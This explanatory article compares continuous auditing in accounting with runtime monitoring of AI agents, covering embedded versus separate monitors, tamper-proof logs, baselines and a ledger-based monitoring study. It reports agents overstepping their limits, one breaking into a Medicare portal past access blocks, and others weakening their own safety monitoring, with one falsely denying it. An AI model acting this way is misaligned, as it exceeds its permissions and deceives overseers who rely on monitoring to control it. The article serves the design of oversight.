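# What continuous assurance in accounting teaches about runtime compliance monitoring of AI agents

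## What continuous auditing is, and why it is compared with monitoring AI agents

In continuous auditing, a company's auditors use automated checks to examine its transactions and controls, during the events or soon after them. Accountants have worked on it since 1989, when computers had begun to record business faster than people could inspect the records. Developers of AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling software tools) now have a similar problem, because their agents log far more actions than anyone can read and a few of those actions break rules. Accountants have learned how automatic checks work, how they fail and how people get round them. Some of that experience should apply to agents, but some depends on features of bookkeeping that agents lack.

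### Audits, controls and exceptions

In an audit, someone who did not do the work examines whether records or conduct meet a stated standard. Much of auditing concerns controls, which are rules or mechanisms that should prevent or detect errors and misconduct. For example, a company's requirement that two managers approve any payment above $10,000 is a control. A program that searches the payment file for payments above $10,000 with a single approver is a check, and each payment it finds is an exception. Someone has to review each exception because it may be innocent. The second manager may have signed on paper, or a clerk may have entered two small invoices as one.

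A traditional audit examines only some of such payments, and does so late. *Continuous Auditing* (2015), a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for auditors who work inside organisations, describes this kind of audit as retrospective. Auditors test a sample of transactions on a fixed cycle, often months after the transactions took place. Samples can easily miss rare events. If 20 payments out of 100,000 lack a second approval and an auditor draws 60 at random, the chance that the sample includes any of the 20 is about 1.2%. Auditors improve on this by looking first at large or odd items, but they have to know beforehand what counts as odd. A program can read all 100,000 payments and flag all 20, provided that the record is truthful and a program can test the rule.

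Despite its name, continuous auditing usually consists of checks run at intervals. The IIA says that how often a check runs should depend on the risk, the rhythm of the business process and how much checking management already does. Its examples include daily tests for duplicate invoices, payroll tests every pay period, monthly tests of purchase cards and a quarterly scan for missing operating system updates. Few of these would catch a problem as it happens, but they shorten the time between an event and its discovery from months to days or weeks.

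### Who runs the checks, and for whom

Continuous auditing and continuous monitoring can use the same program and identical techniques. The work is continuous auditing when auditors run the program and continuous monitoring when management uses it as part of running the business. The two practices differ in the position of the person who reads the results. A payments manager who monitors payments has an interest in a clean report, while an auditor is supposed to have none.

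Continuous assurance is the confidence that the two activities together give to people who rely on the records. For the IIA, those people are mainly senior managers and the board. Internal auditors provide this confidence by running their own checks and testing whether management's monitoring works. Under the IIA's guide, auditors may design a check and then hand it to management, but they should not keep ownership of it, because they would then be auditing their own work.

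Most monitoring of AI agents today is continuous monitoring in this sense, because the company that builds or deploys the agent also runs the checks and reads the alerts.

### From 1989 to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

*Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) traces continuous auditing to a 1989 paper in which the accounting scholars Michael Groomer and Uday Murthy proposed putting audit code inside the database application under audit. Two years later Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described a separate monitoring layer for auditors, which they had developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In 1999 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defined continuous auditing as a method by which independent auditors issue a series of written reports at the same time as the events in question or shortly afterwards, so investors would no longer have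 to wait for the annual report.

The stronger push came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the management of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year and, at larger companies, requires the outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. Testing controls became a recurring expense, and automation became a way to contain it, although few companies went as far as the early papers had described. Continuous auditing also expanded to cover more kinds of data. The first edition of the IIA's guide dealt with transactions, and the 2015 edition added security logs, incidents, changes to system settings and unstructured data such as text and video. This wider range is much closer to the records an AI agent leaves behind.

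### An agent in the Medicare portal

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model receives a task and writes a call to a tool, such as a web browser or a command line. Software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then writes its next call. The stored sequence of messages, tool calls and results is the trajectory, which a monitor uses roughly as an auditor uses ledgers and transaction files. A norm is a rule about what the agent must, may or must not do. A single call can violate a norm, as when an agent deletes a database it had no permission to touch, but some violations appear only over many steps.

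A case from June 2026 shows both the violation and how hard it is to find. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes an internal OpenAI agent that was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Between about four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the agent had got past repeated access blocks.

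OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The assignment was ordinary research that required none of these actions, so the violation was in how the agent carried it out.

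Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the breach at the time. The company's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI began the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, and said this was because it wanted to give a full account. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

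An accountant would recognise most of this. A log held the evidence, but the review came late and an alert went to the wrong people. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports two further incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later.

A daily check like the one the IIA suggests for duplicate invoices would not have prevented the Medicare breach, but it could have cut the 54 days to one if it had recognised the intrusion. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. The company already knew the details of this case, so its claim is weak evidence about the next intrusion, which may look different. OpenAI's other announced remedy, cutting its research environments off from the live internet and serving them stored copies of web pages, is easier to judge.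 It is a control in the accountant's sense and does not depend on anyone reading an alert.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

| Feature | Business transactions | AI agent trajectories | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to millions of payments and entries a year in a large company | Billions of runs at one developer | Agree |
| Logs | Ledgers and system logs | Stored messages, tool calls and results | Agree |
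| Written rules | Approval limits, separation of duties | Task instructions, access permissions, usage policies | Agree |
| Violations | Rare among routine transactions | Rare among routine runs, as far as anyone knows | Agree |
| Reviewers | A small audit staff | A small security or safety team | Agree |
| Structure | Double entry: debits must equal credits | No total that has to balance | Differ |
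| Language | Mostly fixed fields such as amount, date and supplier | Open-ended text and code | Differ |
| Speed | Often days or weeks from order to payment | Often seconds from one step to the next | Differ |
| Reversibility | The company can often cancel or recover a payment | Some actions, such as a data leak, are final | Differ |
| Accountability | Employees and directors can face dismissal or prosecution | The agent cannot, and the developer's liability is unsettled | Differ |

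Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts. Buying $500 of paper, for example, adds $500 to supplies and takes $500 from cash. If a bookkeeper enters only one side, the books don't balance, so simple arithmetic can detect the error, though it can't detect a fraud in which both sides are invented. An agent's trajectory has no such built-in check. The closest thing to a second entry is a record that someone else keeps, such as the log of a server the agent contacted, and the monitor often won't have access to it.

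Open-ended language also lets people disagree about whether a violation took place at all. Information Age describes the agent's earlier activity involving the Institute of Health and Welfare as a failed attempt to reach non-public data. OpenAI, as Smalley and Greig report, thought the episode "seemed consistent with public access" and was too minor to meet its criterion for disclosure. There is much less room for disagreement about a $12,000 payment with one approver. But auditors also have to judge whether an expense was reasonable or a contract genuine, and they can't settle those questions from a fixed field.

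Accountability may be the deepest difference. Controls in a company work partly by deterrence. A clerk who knows that someone checks the payments, and that theft leads to dismissal or court, has a reason not to steal. Nobody can dismiss or prosecute an agent in that sense, so deterrence has to work on the company behind it, and the law on this is unfinished. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. A government review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by their models. The government also plans a regulator with power to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report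 cybersecurity incidents quickly. Such checks would resemble an outside audit, but examining a model is different from reviewing what its agents do each day.

### Who proposed the transfer

Minkkinen and colleagues explicitly connected continuous auditing to AI in 2022. They defined continuous auditing of AI as a nearly real-time electronic system that supports auditors by automatically and continuously assessing whether an AI system is consistent with relevant norms and standards. They wanted such a system because an AI system that learns can pass a yearly audit and stop meeting the standards a few months later. They also said that a principle such as "be fair" has to be turned into a specific norm or standard before a machine can check it continuously.

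They then scored the existing tools and frameworks for auditing AI, giving each a point for every criterion of continuous auditing it met. The six criteria were real-time operation, repetition, automation, data collection, predetermined criteria and attention to legal requirements. Eighteen, the largest group, scored two or less, and ten scored three or four. Those that scored higher included FairLearn, a software toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness in AI systems, and capAI, a procedure for showing conformity with the European Union's AI Act. The conclusion that few frameworks fit is sound for its date, but the scores measure how closely the descriptions matched a definition, so a high score doesn't show that a tool catches violations. Much of the material concerned fairness and ethics, and hardly any of it resembles a monitor that reads an agent's tool calls.

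Minkkinen and colleagues think that borrowing accountants' frameworks directly would not fill the gap either, because those frameworks follow business processes such as purchase orders and invoices. Anyone adapting them would first have to decide what is being audited, which parts of the work people should keep, and which institutions back the result. They also anticipated a regress, in which the automatic auditor of an opaque system may need an auditor of its own. They recommended keeping the auditing system simpler and more transparent than the system it audits. This is harder when the monitor is itself a language model.

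In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Ekaputra and colleagues (2024) proposed a blueprint for the infrastructure that continuous auditing of AI needs. They called an AI system auditable if an auditor can obtain accurate and relevant evidence from it to answer concrete questions, and they studied such questions in two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key information from environmental permits, and its staff wanted to know how the model's average confidence for each type of information changed over time. In the other, a platform for health data, the question was whether the software had checked a patient's consent before collecting the data. From these projects they drew four requirements: identify the relevant evidence across the system's whole life, collect it flexibly from components that use different formats, automate the collection, and make the results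 easy to analyse for people with different backgrounds. They knew of no set of tools that met all four, and their own prototype, AuditBox, implemented only part of the blueprint.

The questions in both projects have short factual answers that a well-designed log can supply. "Did the consent check run?" is similar to "Did a second manager approve?", so the accountants' methods should work for it with little change. The question in the Medicare case was less clear-cut, because it was whether a research task allowed the agent to keep trying after a website had refused it. Answering that requires a complete log of the agent's steps, but someone still has to decide what the task permitted.

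## Where the monitor sits, what it records and who can change it

Where a logging program runs partly determines how complete its log is. Accountants have tried running it inside the application under audit and on a separate machine that receives data from the application. The choice affects what the auditors see, how much they slow the business down and who could tamper with their checks. Developers of AI agents have to make the same choice.

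### Inside the application or beside it

Groomer and Murthy's *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (2018, a reprint of their 1989 paper) describes an embedded audit module, a section of code built into an application program that continuously captures information an auditor would want. Suppose a clerk enters a supplier's invoice for $12,000 and presses save. The module runs as part of the application's routine for saving invoices, and compares the amount, the supplier and the clerk's user name with the auditors' rules. If the invoice matches one of the rules, the module copies the details into an audit table, and the application carries on. An auditor later reads the table on a separate screen. Groomer and Murthy built their version on the Ingres database system, and meant it to help auditors test whether staff follow the controls and whether the recorded amounts are right.

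A module in this position can record events that later reports don't show. If the clerk deletes the $12,000 invoice a minute later and enters two for $6,000, each below the limit for a second approval, the module can record the deletion and both new invoices. A list of unpaid invoices printed that night would show two ordinary-looking $6,000 invoices but not the deleted one.

But every check uses computing time that the application needs. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, warned that software probes in a large operational system are an intrusion and can slow it down. The auditors may formally own the module, but another department controls access to it, and the application's programmers and database administrators can usually edit it, switch it off or delete rows from its table. A routine software update can also break it by accident.

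A separate monitoring layer largely removes this exposure. It receives copies of the data and checks them on a machine that the auditors control, so the application's staff can't rewrite the checks and the auditors can't damage the application. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2006) describes a pilot at the engineering company Siemens that ran as an independent system with read-only access to the company's software. But a separate layer can only check the data it receives. If the export leaves out deleted invoices, no check on the auditors' machine will find them. Accountants had still not settled which design was better two decades after the first papers, when *Continuous Auditing in ERP System Environments* (Kuhn and Sutton, 2010) set out the strengths and weaknesses of each as a basis for further research.

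A monitor for an AI agent can sit inside the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, where it sees each call before it runs and could hold it back. It can also sit outside, as a separate service that reads stored trajectories. The inside monitor can act sooner, whereas a review of stored runs can come weeks too late, as it did in the Medicare case. But it may also be easier to tamper with. Payments clerks can't normally rewrite the payment program, but many agents have a command line and permission to edit files, so an agent may be able to change a check that runs in the same environment.

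### The system at AT&T Bell Laboratories

At about the same time as Groomer and Murthy, Vasarhelyi and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories started with a monitor outside the system it audited. The laboratory's archive lists *Continuous Process Audit System*, a paper from October 1989. Vasarhelyi and Halper (2018), in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems*, a reprint of their 1991 article, explained that they designed the system for internal auditors who had to examine large, paperless, real-time systems. A survey of an internal audit department had identified such systems as potentially a very large risk to the company. These systems ran on mainframes, often with several copies in data centres around the country.

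The developers began with the operational reports that these systems already produced for managers. A data network carried copies of the key reports to an independent audit workstation at a central location. The workstation stored each report in raw form, and software then extracted the figures into a database.

An auditor who logged in and chose a system saw it as a flowchart. The top chart showed the whole system and could show the number of current exceptions and alarms. From there the auditor could open more detailed charts of each part, with measurements beside them. For billing, these included the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of serious data errors, and the total dollar value of the bills issued. The software compared each measurement with a standard and displayed an alarm if the figure exceeded it. It also tested equations that tied the figures together.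 Vasarhelyi recommended several levels of alarm, so that a small fault in the audit system would not look like a crisis in billing.

The auditor could also open a copy of the report a figure came from and check whether the extraction software had misread a column. But reports mostly contain totals. A report that 400,000 bills went out and 1,200 did not doesn't help an auditor find one false bill among the 400,000. And because the audited system wrote the reports, any miscount it made would be passed on to the workstation.

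Vasarhelyi therefore described the workstation as a first phase, measurement, which draws figures from a system's regular output, such as end-of-day reports. In the second phase, monitoring, the auditors would place modules inside the live systems, equipped with the rules they had worked out at the workstation. Real-time monitoring in his sense checks a process while it runs and can interrupt or alter it. To limit the disruption, he advised installing the modules when a major system was already due for an overhaul.

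He also suggested a compromise. Databases already record changes in backup and recovery traces so that staff can restore data after a failure. Auditors could copy these traces to their own machine and get transaction-level detail with little extra load on the system. The developers tested their prototype on two very large financial systems, but it used only measurement, so in 1996 the greater power of the inside modules was still a forecast.

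The order of the two phases suits agents well. A developer can first run a new monitor on stored trajectories to see what it flags. It makes sense to put the monitor in the path of live calls only after that, because each false alarm there interrupts someone's work. The compromise also has a counterpart for agents, since a monitor that can get the logs of the servers an agent contacts needs no code in the agent's environment.

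### Why an automatic log is strong evidence

A handwritten ledger may not show that someone erased an entry and wrote a new one, or filled in last month's page today. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi argue in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining* that an event log overcomes this limit. Their subject is process mining, which means reconstructing from computer logs how work was actually done. They think the log is valuable less for its size than because a system writes it automatically and independently of the person under audit, giving the auditor a second check on every entry.

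An example invoice from AT&T for internet services illustrates the difference between the data employees type in and the event log. The typed data give a posting date of 10 February 2010 and a final value of $120. The event log shows that Mike entered the invoice at 8:23 on the morning of 12 February with a value of $100, and that John changed the value to $120 at 8:43 and signed the invoice at 8:44. The typed data don't show that the posting date was two days too early or that John raised the amount a minute before approving the invoice.

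The log still doesn't show why John made the change. AT&T may have telephoned with a corrected bill, and an auditor would have to ask. A large company's software scatters the relevant entries over many tables, and before assembling them the auditor has to decide which activities matter and whether to treat an invoice, an order or a whole purchase as one case. Some system administrators switch logging off or restrict it to save disk space and computing time, although Jans and colleagues think this matters less now that storage is cheap. Events that people keep out of the system leave no entry. Jans and colleagues set aside the possibility that the person under audit gets into the system and alters the log, because any kind of audit would be vulnerable to that.

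An agent's trajectory mixes the two kinds of data in their example. The agent writes its own messages, explanations and final report, which are like the posting date that Mike typed. Other software records the calls it carried out and the responses it received, which are like the timestamps. A check on an agent should rely on the software's records wherever possible. If an agent reports that it used only public data, the server's responses are better evidence of whether it bypassed a refusal. The question that Jans and colleagues set aside is a practical one here, because some agents can write to the disk that stores their own logs, and a log is independent of an agent only if the agent cannot edit it.

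Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people recognise when the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by its supplier and the organisation using it. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. For those systems, the log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

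The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Other articles require suppliers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI documented within two months, though the act probably wouldn't have covered an internal research agent. The act leaves the log with the companies that supply or run the system and doesn't require anyone independent to hold it.

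### A black box for the auditors

Independent auditors can fail as well. *Lessons for China and other Developing Economies* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2003) cites a random audit of 100 Chinese state-owned enterprises in December 1999. It found that 81 had reported false assets, worth 3.8 billion yuan in all, and 89 had reported false profits. Accounting firms had previously audited the same 100 enterprises and given 62 of them a clean opinion. These figures don't show whether the firms were dishonest or careless, but either way their approval was weak evidence that the accounts were accurate. When the paper appeared, Enron's recent collapse in the United States had also brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

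Alles and colleagues thought that continuous auditing might be even more open to collusion between managers and auditors than traditional auditing. An auditor who agrees to a lenient setting in an automatic check can hide more than one who agrees to overlook a single contract, because the check keeps letting problems through until someone changes the setting.

Their remedy was to log the audit itself. Managers keep the business under control, auditors check the managers, and a third party could then use the log to check the auditors. In a 2004 paper, which Jans and colleagues quote, they called it a "black box" log, after the recorders in passenger aircraft. The log would be read-only, and a third party would control it. It would record what the auditors did, especially their dealings with management and their choice of measurements and models, and would come with software for searching it.

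A reviewer from another firm could use such a log to reconstruct how the auditors reached a clean opinion. Auditors who took over a client would inherit a reliable account of earlier work. The main benefit, though, was supposed to be deterrence, because auditors who know that an outsider can retrace their steps have more reason to refuse a favour.

In the 2003 proposal, controllers, auditors and senior managers have to acknowledge an alarm with an electronic signature, which can become part of a permanent log. Exceptionally large discrepancies could go directly to a regulator. Enron's former chief executive, Jeff Skilling, told Congress that nobody could know everything going on in so large a corporation. Alles and colleagues argue that continuous assurance would have made that claim much harder to make.

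Managers and auditors can get round the black box by colluding in person, and the log won't deter anyone if nobody reads it. The black box also requires trust in the third party that keeps it, though that party has a narrower job than an auditor. It has to keep the record intact and hand it over on request, but it need not judge whether a contract was genuine. Cost was probably a bigger obstacle. As Jans and colleagues point out, someone would have had to develop a way of recording audit work automatically, whereas companies' own software was often writing event logs already.

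The proposal fits AI monitors better than it fitted human auditors because most of a software monitor's work already exists as text and numbers, including its version, its instructions, its alert threshold and the score it gave each trajectory. A developer could send all of this to an outside body as it arises, along with a note of every alert that an employee dismissed. Signed acknowledgement would also have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's warning sat unread in a public inbox. If the procedure had required a signature, OpenAI would have seen within hours that it was missing and known to telephone.

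### Writing the record once

An organisation that adopts a new rule or learns of a new kind of incident may want to check agent runs it stored months ago. If the monitor is a language model, this normally means feeding it the complete record of every run again for each new norm, and these records are long. The AT&T workstation avoided a similar burden by extracting the important figures once. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the same idea works for agents.

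The system has two roles, a writer and a reader, both filled by the same language model, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The writer reads each trajectory once and produces a ledger, a short factual record of what the agent did. It is not given the norms and is instructed to include no judgements, so the same ledger can be checked later against norms that nobody has thought of yet. The reader then receives the ledger and one norm, but not the trajectory, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

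The ledger took two forms. The structured ledger had seven fixed sections, including the user's request, the actions that changed something, and a count of operations. The narrative ledger was a chronological prose account of about 1,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

The evaluation used 900 trajectories from three public benchmarks. SHADE-Arena supplied 300 long runs, in half of which the agent had completed a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one. τ-bench supplied 300 runs of airline and retail customer service, and τ²-bench supplied 300 runs of telephone support in which the customer also used software tools. Some norms prohibited a single action, such as completing a purchase. Others restated those prohibitions in plain words without naming tools. A third group depended on several facts together, such as a ban on emailing anyone whose address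 the user had not mentioned. Scripts determined the correct answers from the tool results, without relying on a model's judgment.

The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen violating trajectory gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares the narrative ledger with rereading by the same model. Its last row comes from a further test on computer-use tasks.

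| Trajectories and norms | AUC, narrative ledger | AUC, rereading | Tokens per check, ledger | Tokens per check, rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single actions | 0.889 | 0.884 | 2,100 | 30,000 |
| SHADE-Arena, plain wording | 0.894 | 0.847 | 2,100 | 30,000 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined facts | 0.777 | 0.703 | 2,100 | 30,000 |
| τ-bench, single actions | 0.938 | 0.830 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
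| τ-bench, plain wording | 0.920 | 0.769 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Computer use, sabotage | 0.770 | 0.896 | 2,100 | 17,000 |

The ledger was significantly more accurate than rereading on four of the eight sets of norms in the main test, with no significant difference on the other four. The ledger probably did better, even though it is only a summary, because a small model loses track of details in 30,000 tokens of tool output. When the rereading model had to list the relevant actions before deciding, its disadvantage mostly disappeared, but it then had to repeat that work for every norm. On the norms that combined facts, the small model with a ledger also beat a 31-billion-parameter model that reread everything, by 0.777 to 0.713. Most of the gain over rereading on these norms came from one of them, the ban on emailing recipients whom the user had not mentioned.

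Let *W* be the number of tokens needed to write a ledger, *L* the number needed to check it once and *T* the number needed to check the full trajectory once. Then *k* separate checks use *W* + *kL* tokens with a ledger and *kT* without one, so the ledger uses fewer once *k* exceeds *W*/(*T* − *L*). On SHADE-Arena *T* is about 30,100 and *L* about 2,100, and the reported totals imply a *W* of roughly 32,000, so the ledger saves tokens from the second check onward. Eight checks use about 49,000 tokens instead of 240,000. The saving depends on norms arriving one at a time. In a test with ten norms in a single request, rereading the full trajectory reached similar accuracy with a similar number of tokens.

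Ledgers did worse wherever the writer had left out information needed to check a later norm. In the computer-use tasks, the evidence was in file contents and command output, which made up most of the log and which the writer had to shorten drastically. On two norms about what a message said or whether the user had asked for an action, the ledger trailed rereading by 0.127. In the telephone-support runs, ledgers often recorded an action without specifying whether the agent or the customer had taken it, which caused false alarms. The ledger's format also affected which details it kept. Nagarajan and colleagues checked whether the entry for each of 611 actions included the recipient, amount or file involved. Entries in the narrative ledger did so for 71% of the actions, and those in the basic structured ledger for 30%. In one case the structured ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line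 without the amount, so it could not be used to check a norm about spending.

For the τ-bench norms about single actions, a plain script that listed each tool call with its addresses, amounts and dates scored 0.963, higher than the narrative ledger. Part of its advantage came from better data, because the text given to the models omitted the tool calls for half of those runs. On norms that combined facts, the same script scored 0.496, no better than chance, because its list did not include the user's messages. Both results depended on which data reached the checker, as was also the case with the exports from a payment system.

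An omission from a ledger affects every later check, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original trajectories and have a person read them before any serious decision. The AT&T workstation similarly kept its raw reports for the auditor. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to make the ledger's writer leave something out. Until someone does, ledgers look good for searching old runs for ordinary violations but doubtful as a defence against an agent that hides what it is doing.

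### Who controls the settings

A monitor's settings determine which runs it reads, which norms it applies, how high a score must be to raise an alert, and who receives the alert. Anyone who can change these settings can stop the monitor from detecting or reporting violations without touching its code. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases in which agents did something close to this. OpenAI disclosed on 20 October that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

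The explanation matters for judging the agents, but much less for designing the control. If a clerk can switch off the check on payments, the control is weak whatever the clerk's reasons. The agents in these cases could weaken the monitoring, and instructions alone did not stop them. The false denial also shows that asking an agent is not a reliable way to find out whether it changed the settings. A log of those changes, stored where the agent can't write, would provide direct evidence.

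The accountants' remedy used at Siemens can be adapted for agents by giving the monitor read-only access to the agent's work and giving the agent no access to the monitor. This is stronger than a rule against tampering, but only as strong as the barrier that enforces it, as the Medicare breach showed. It is safer to run the monitor on separate machines, under accounts whose passwords never appear in the agent's environment. An alarm should also sound when the monitor stops running, since a monitor that someone has switched off reports nothing, just like one that has found no violations.

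The team that builds an agent may also tamper with its monitor. Each alert delays the tasks the team wants the agent to finish, so the team is always tempted to raise the alert threshold a little. In accounting terms this team is management, and a separate group should own the settings. Before their tests, Nagarajan and colleagues froze the text of each norm and computed its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text. The same technique would help an outsider verify a monitor's settings. A developer that deposited hashes of its norms and thresholds with a regulator or an audit firm could keep the settings confidential but could not change them unnoticed.

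The monitor may also be the same language model as the agent. The usual tests of an auditor's independence, which concern personal and financial ties, don't apply to two copies of a model, but the copies are likely to make the same mistakes. If the model tends to misread a certain instruction as permission, the monitor may approve what the agent got wrong. A text that misleads the agent may well mislead the monitor too. Similarly, if two auditors are trained on the same faulty manual, the second will catch the first one's carelessness but not the errors in the manual.

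A different model reduces this risk but may be a worse monitor. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the same ledgers to Qwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model from another developer, its AUC on the SHADE-Arena norms that combine facts was 0.648, compared with 0.777 for Gemma. Qwen was also the smaller model, so the drop can't be attributed to the change of developer alone. They did not test a model monitoring copies of itself. The agents in their τ-bench runs were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither related to Gemma.

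A script can check norms about a recipient, an amount or a date in a fixed field. It doesn't interpret text the way the agent does, and the wording of an email can't override a match. A developer who can afford one more monitor would probably get a more independent check from such a script than from a second copy of the agent's model.

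## Turning rules and expectations into automatic checks

Companies write their rules for people, who know without being told that a $10,000 limit also covers an invoice in euros. A script needs this spelled out, so before it can test the rule, someone has to decide how the rule applies in such cases and find the fields in the record needed to check them.

Some checks need much more of this work than others. Vasarhelyi, in *Research Center Presentation*, described a project to automate parts of the sales audit at Procter & Gamble. The researchers classified audit steps as manual, deterministic, table comparison, or historical and stochastic. A deterministic check applies a fixed rule, usually to one transaction. A table comparison can check a system's current settings against those management approved. A historical or stochastic check uses past figures to estimate what today's figure should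 be and flags a large difference.

### A fixed rule on one transaction

A first version of the check on large payments flags every payment above $10,000 with fewer than two approvals. An invoice for $9,800 comes to $10,584 with 8% sales tax, so the programmer has to decide whether the limit applies before or after tax. One manager may have two user accounts, so the program should count people rather than accounts. An approval dated the day after the payment probably shouldn't count. The finished check might flag a payment if its value in dollars, including tax, exceeds 10,000 and fewer than two different people approved it before the money left.

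This version still misses a clerk who splits a $12,000 invoice into two for $6,000. The program could add up everything a supplier bills within seven days, but it would then also flag a supplier who made two real deliveries in a week.

Programming the checks is easy compared with knowing what to look for. Vasarhelyi reported on a project at the insurance company MetLife that examined more than 200,000 wire transfers. The records contained little information, the researchers knew little about the parts of the business that supplied them, and they had no known frauds to train a model on. They wrote filters for specific conditions and trends and began working on a way to weight the filters together, but they still needed people to verify in the field the transfers the filters flagged.

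Agents are generally harder to check than payment systems because they can get the same result in more ways. A payment program usually offers one or two ways to pay a supplier, and each records the same fields in the same table. An agent with a command line can delete a file with the usual command, overwrite it with an empty one, or write a short program that does either. A check that searches for the delete command would miss the other two. It is safer to test the effect by listing the files in a protected folder before and after each call and flagging any that have disappeared or become empty.

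### Comparing settings with an approved baseline

Auditors can also examine the control itself. If a company's software blocks large payments that lack a second approval, and that setting has been on all month, auditors have less need to check each payment. They store a copy of the approved settings, called a baseline, and a program regularly compares the live settings with it.

The Siemens pilot, which Alles and colleagues built for the company's internal IT auditors in the United States, monitored controls rather than individual transactions. It ran on top of SAP software, which large companies use for purchasing, accounting and much else. To save money and time, the developers closely followed the existing audit program, the approved list of steps that auditors carry out at each site. But they could not copy it line by line, because many steps mixed a part that a machine could test with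 a part that it could not, and they had to separate the two.

The hypothetical audit step "Confirm that password rules are adequate" combines a question of fact, whether the system requires at least 12 characters, with a question of judgement, whether 12 is enough for a system that holds salary data. A person can answer the question of judgement once a year and write the result into the baseline, and a machine can answer the question of fact every night. Much of what looks like judgement in an audit is probably an unwritten rule that auditors apply the same way at every site.

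Alles and colleagues concluded that people "grossly underestimated" how far audit procedures and judgement can be formalised, meaning turned into steps that a machine can follow. Vasarhelyi made a rough estimate from the Siemens projects as a whole that deterministic checks might monitor 20–40% of the controls, and that auditors might be able to convert another 20–40% into a form that a machine could monitor. That would leave 20–60% of the controls to people. These ranges are wide and come from one company, so another company probably should not plan around them.

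Developers also have to learn the auditors' unwritten rules. For the AT&T system, Vasarhelyi and his colleagues interviewed auditors and read their working papers to find the steps they already followed. They used interview techniques from the expert systems of the time to draw out rules that nobody had formulated. They then watched auditors use the prototype and built more of their expertise into it. The knowledge was "diffuse", and the developers consulted a much wider set of experts than they had planned.

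*Continuous control monitoring*, an article in the professional magazine Compact, describes how SAP Process Control tests the setting for a three-way match, which allows the software to pay an invoice only if it agrees with the order and the delivery record. If the setting is wrong, the tool opens an issue and sends it with the test result to the person responsible for the control. It can also read the full history of changes to the settings. Suppose someone switches the match off at 10 a.m., pays a false invoice, and switches it back on at 2 p.m. A nightly comparison would miss this, but the history would contain both changes. The history exists only if the company has turned on change logging for the table that stores the setting, so the baseline should include the logging switch.

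This kind of check needs little change to work for agents. An agent's settings include the tools it can call, the folders it can write to, the internet addresses it can reach, the passwords in its environment and the standing instructions it receives. A program can compare all of these with an approved copy, because they are stored as files or database entries. This comparison could have exposed the change in the two cases where OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring. The change history matters more for agents than it did at Siemens, because an agent can alter a setting and restore it within seconds.

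Comparing settings with a baseline doesn't test whether the baseline is sound. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had access to the live internet. If the approved settings for OpenAI's research environment allowed that, the comparison would have passed every day up to the breach. Now that OpenAI says it is replacing live access with stored pages, a daily comparison is a simple way to confirm that nobody has reopened the connection.

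### Estimating what the figures should be

Some errors break no rule on any single transaction and change no setting. If a tape of telephone call records goes missing before billing, each bill that goes out may still be correct. Auditors can notice the loss only by comparing the total with what they expected.

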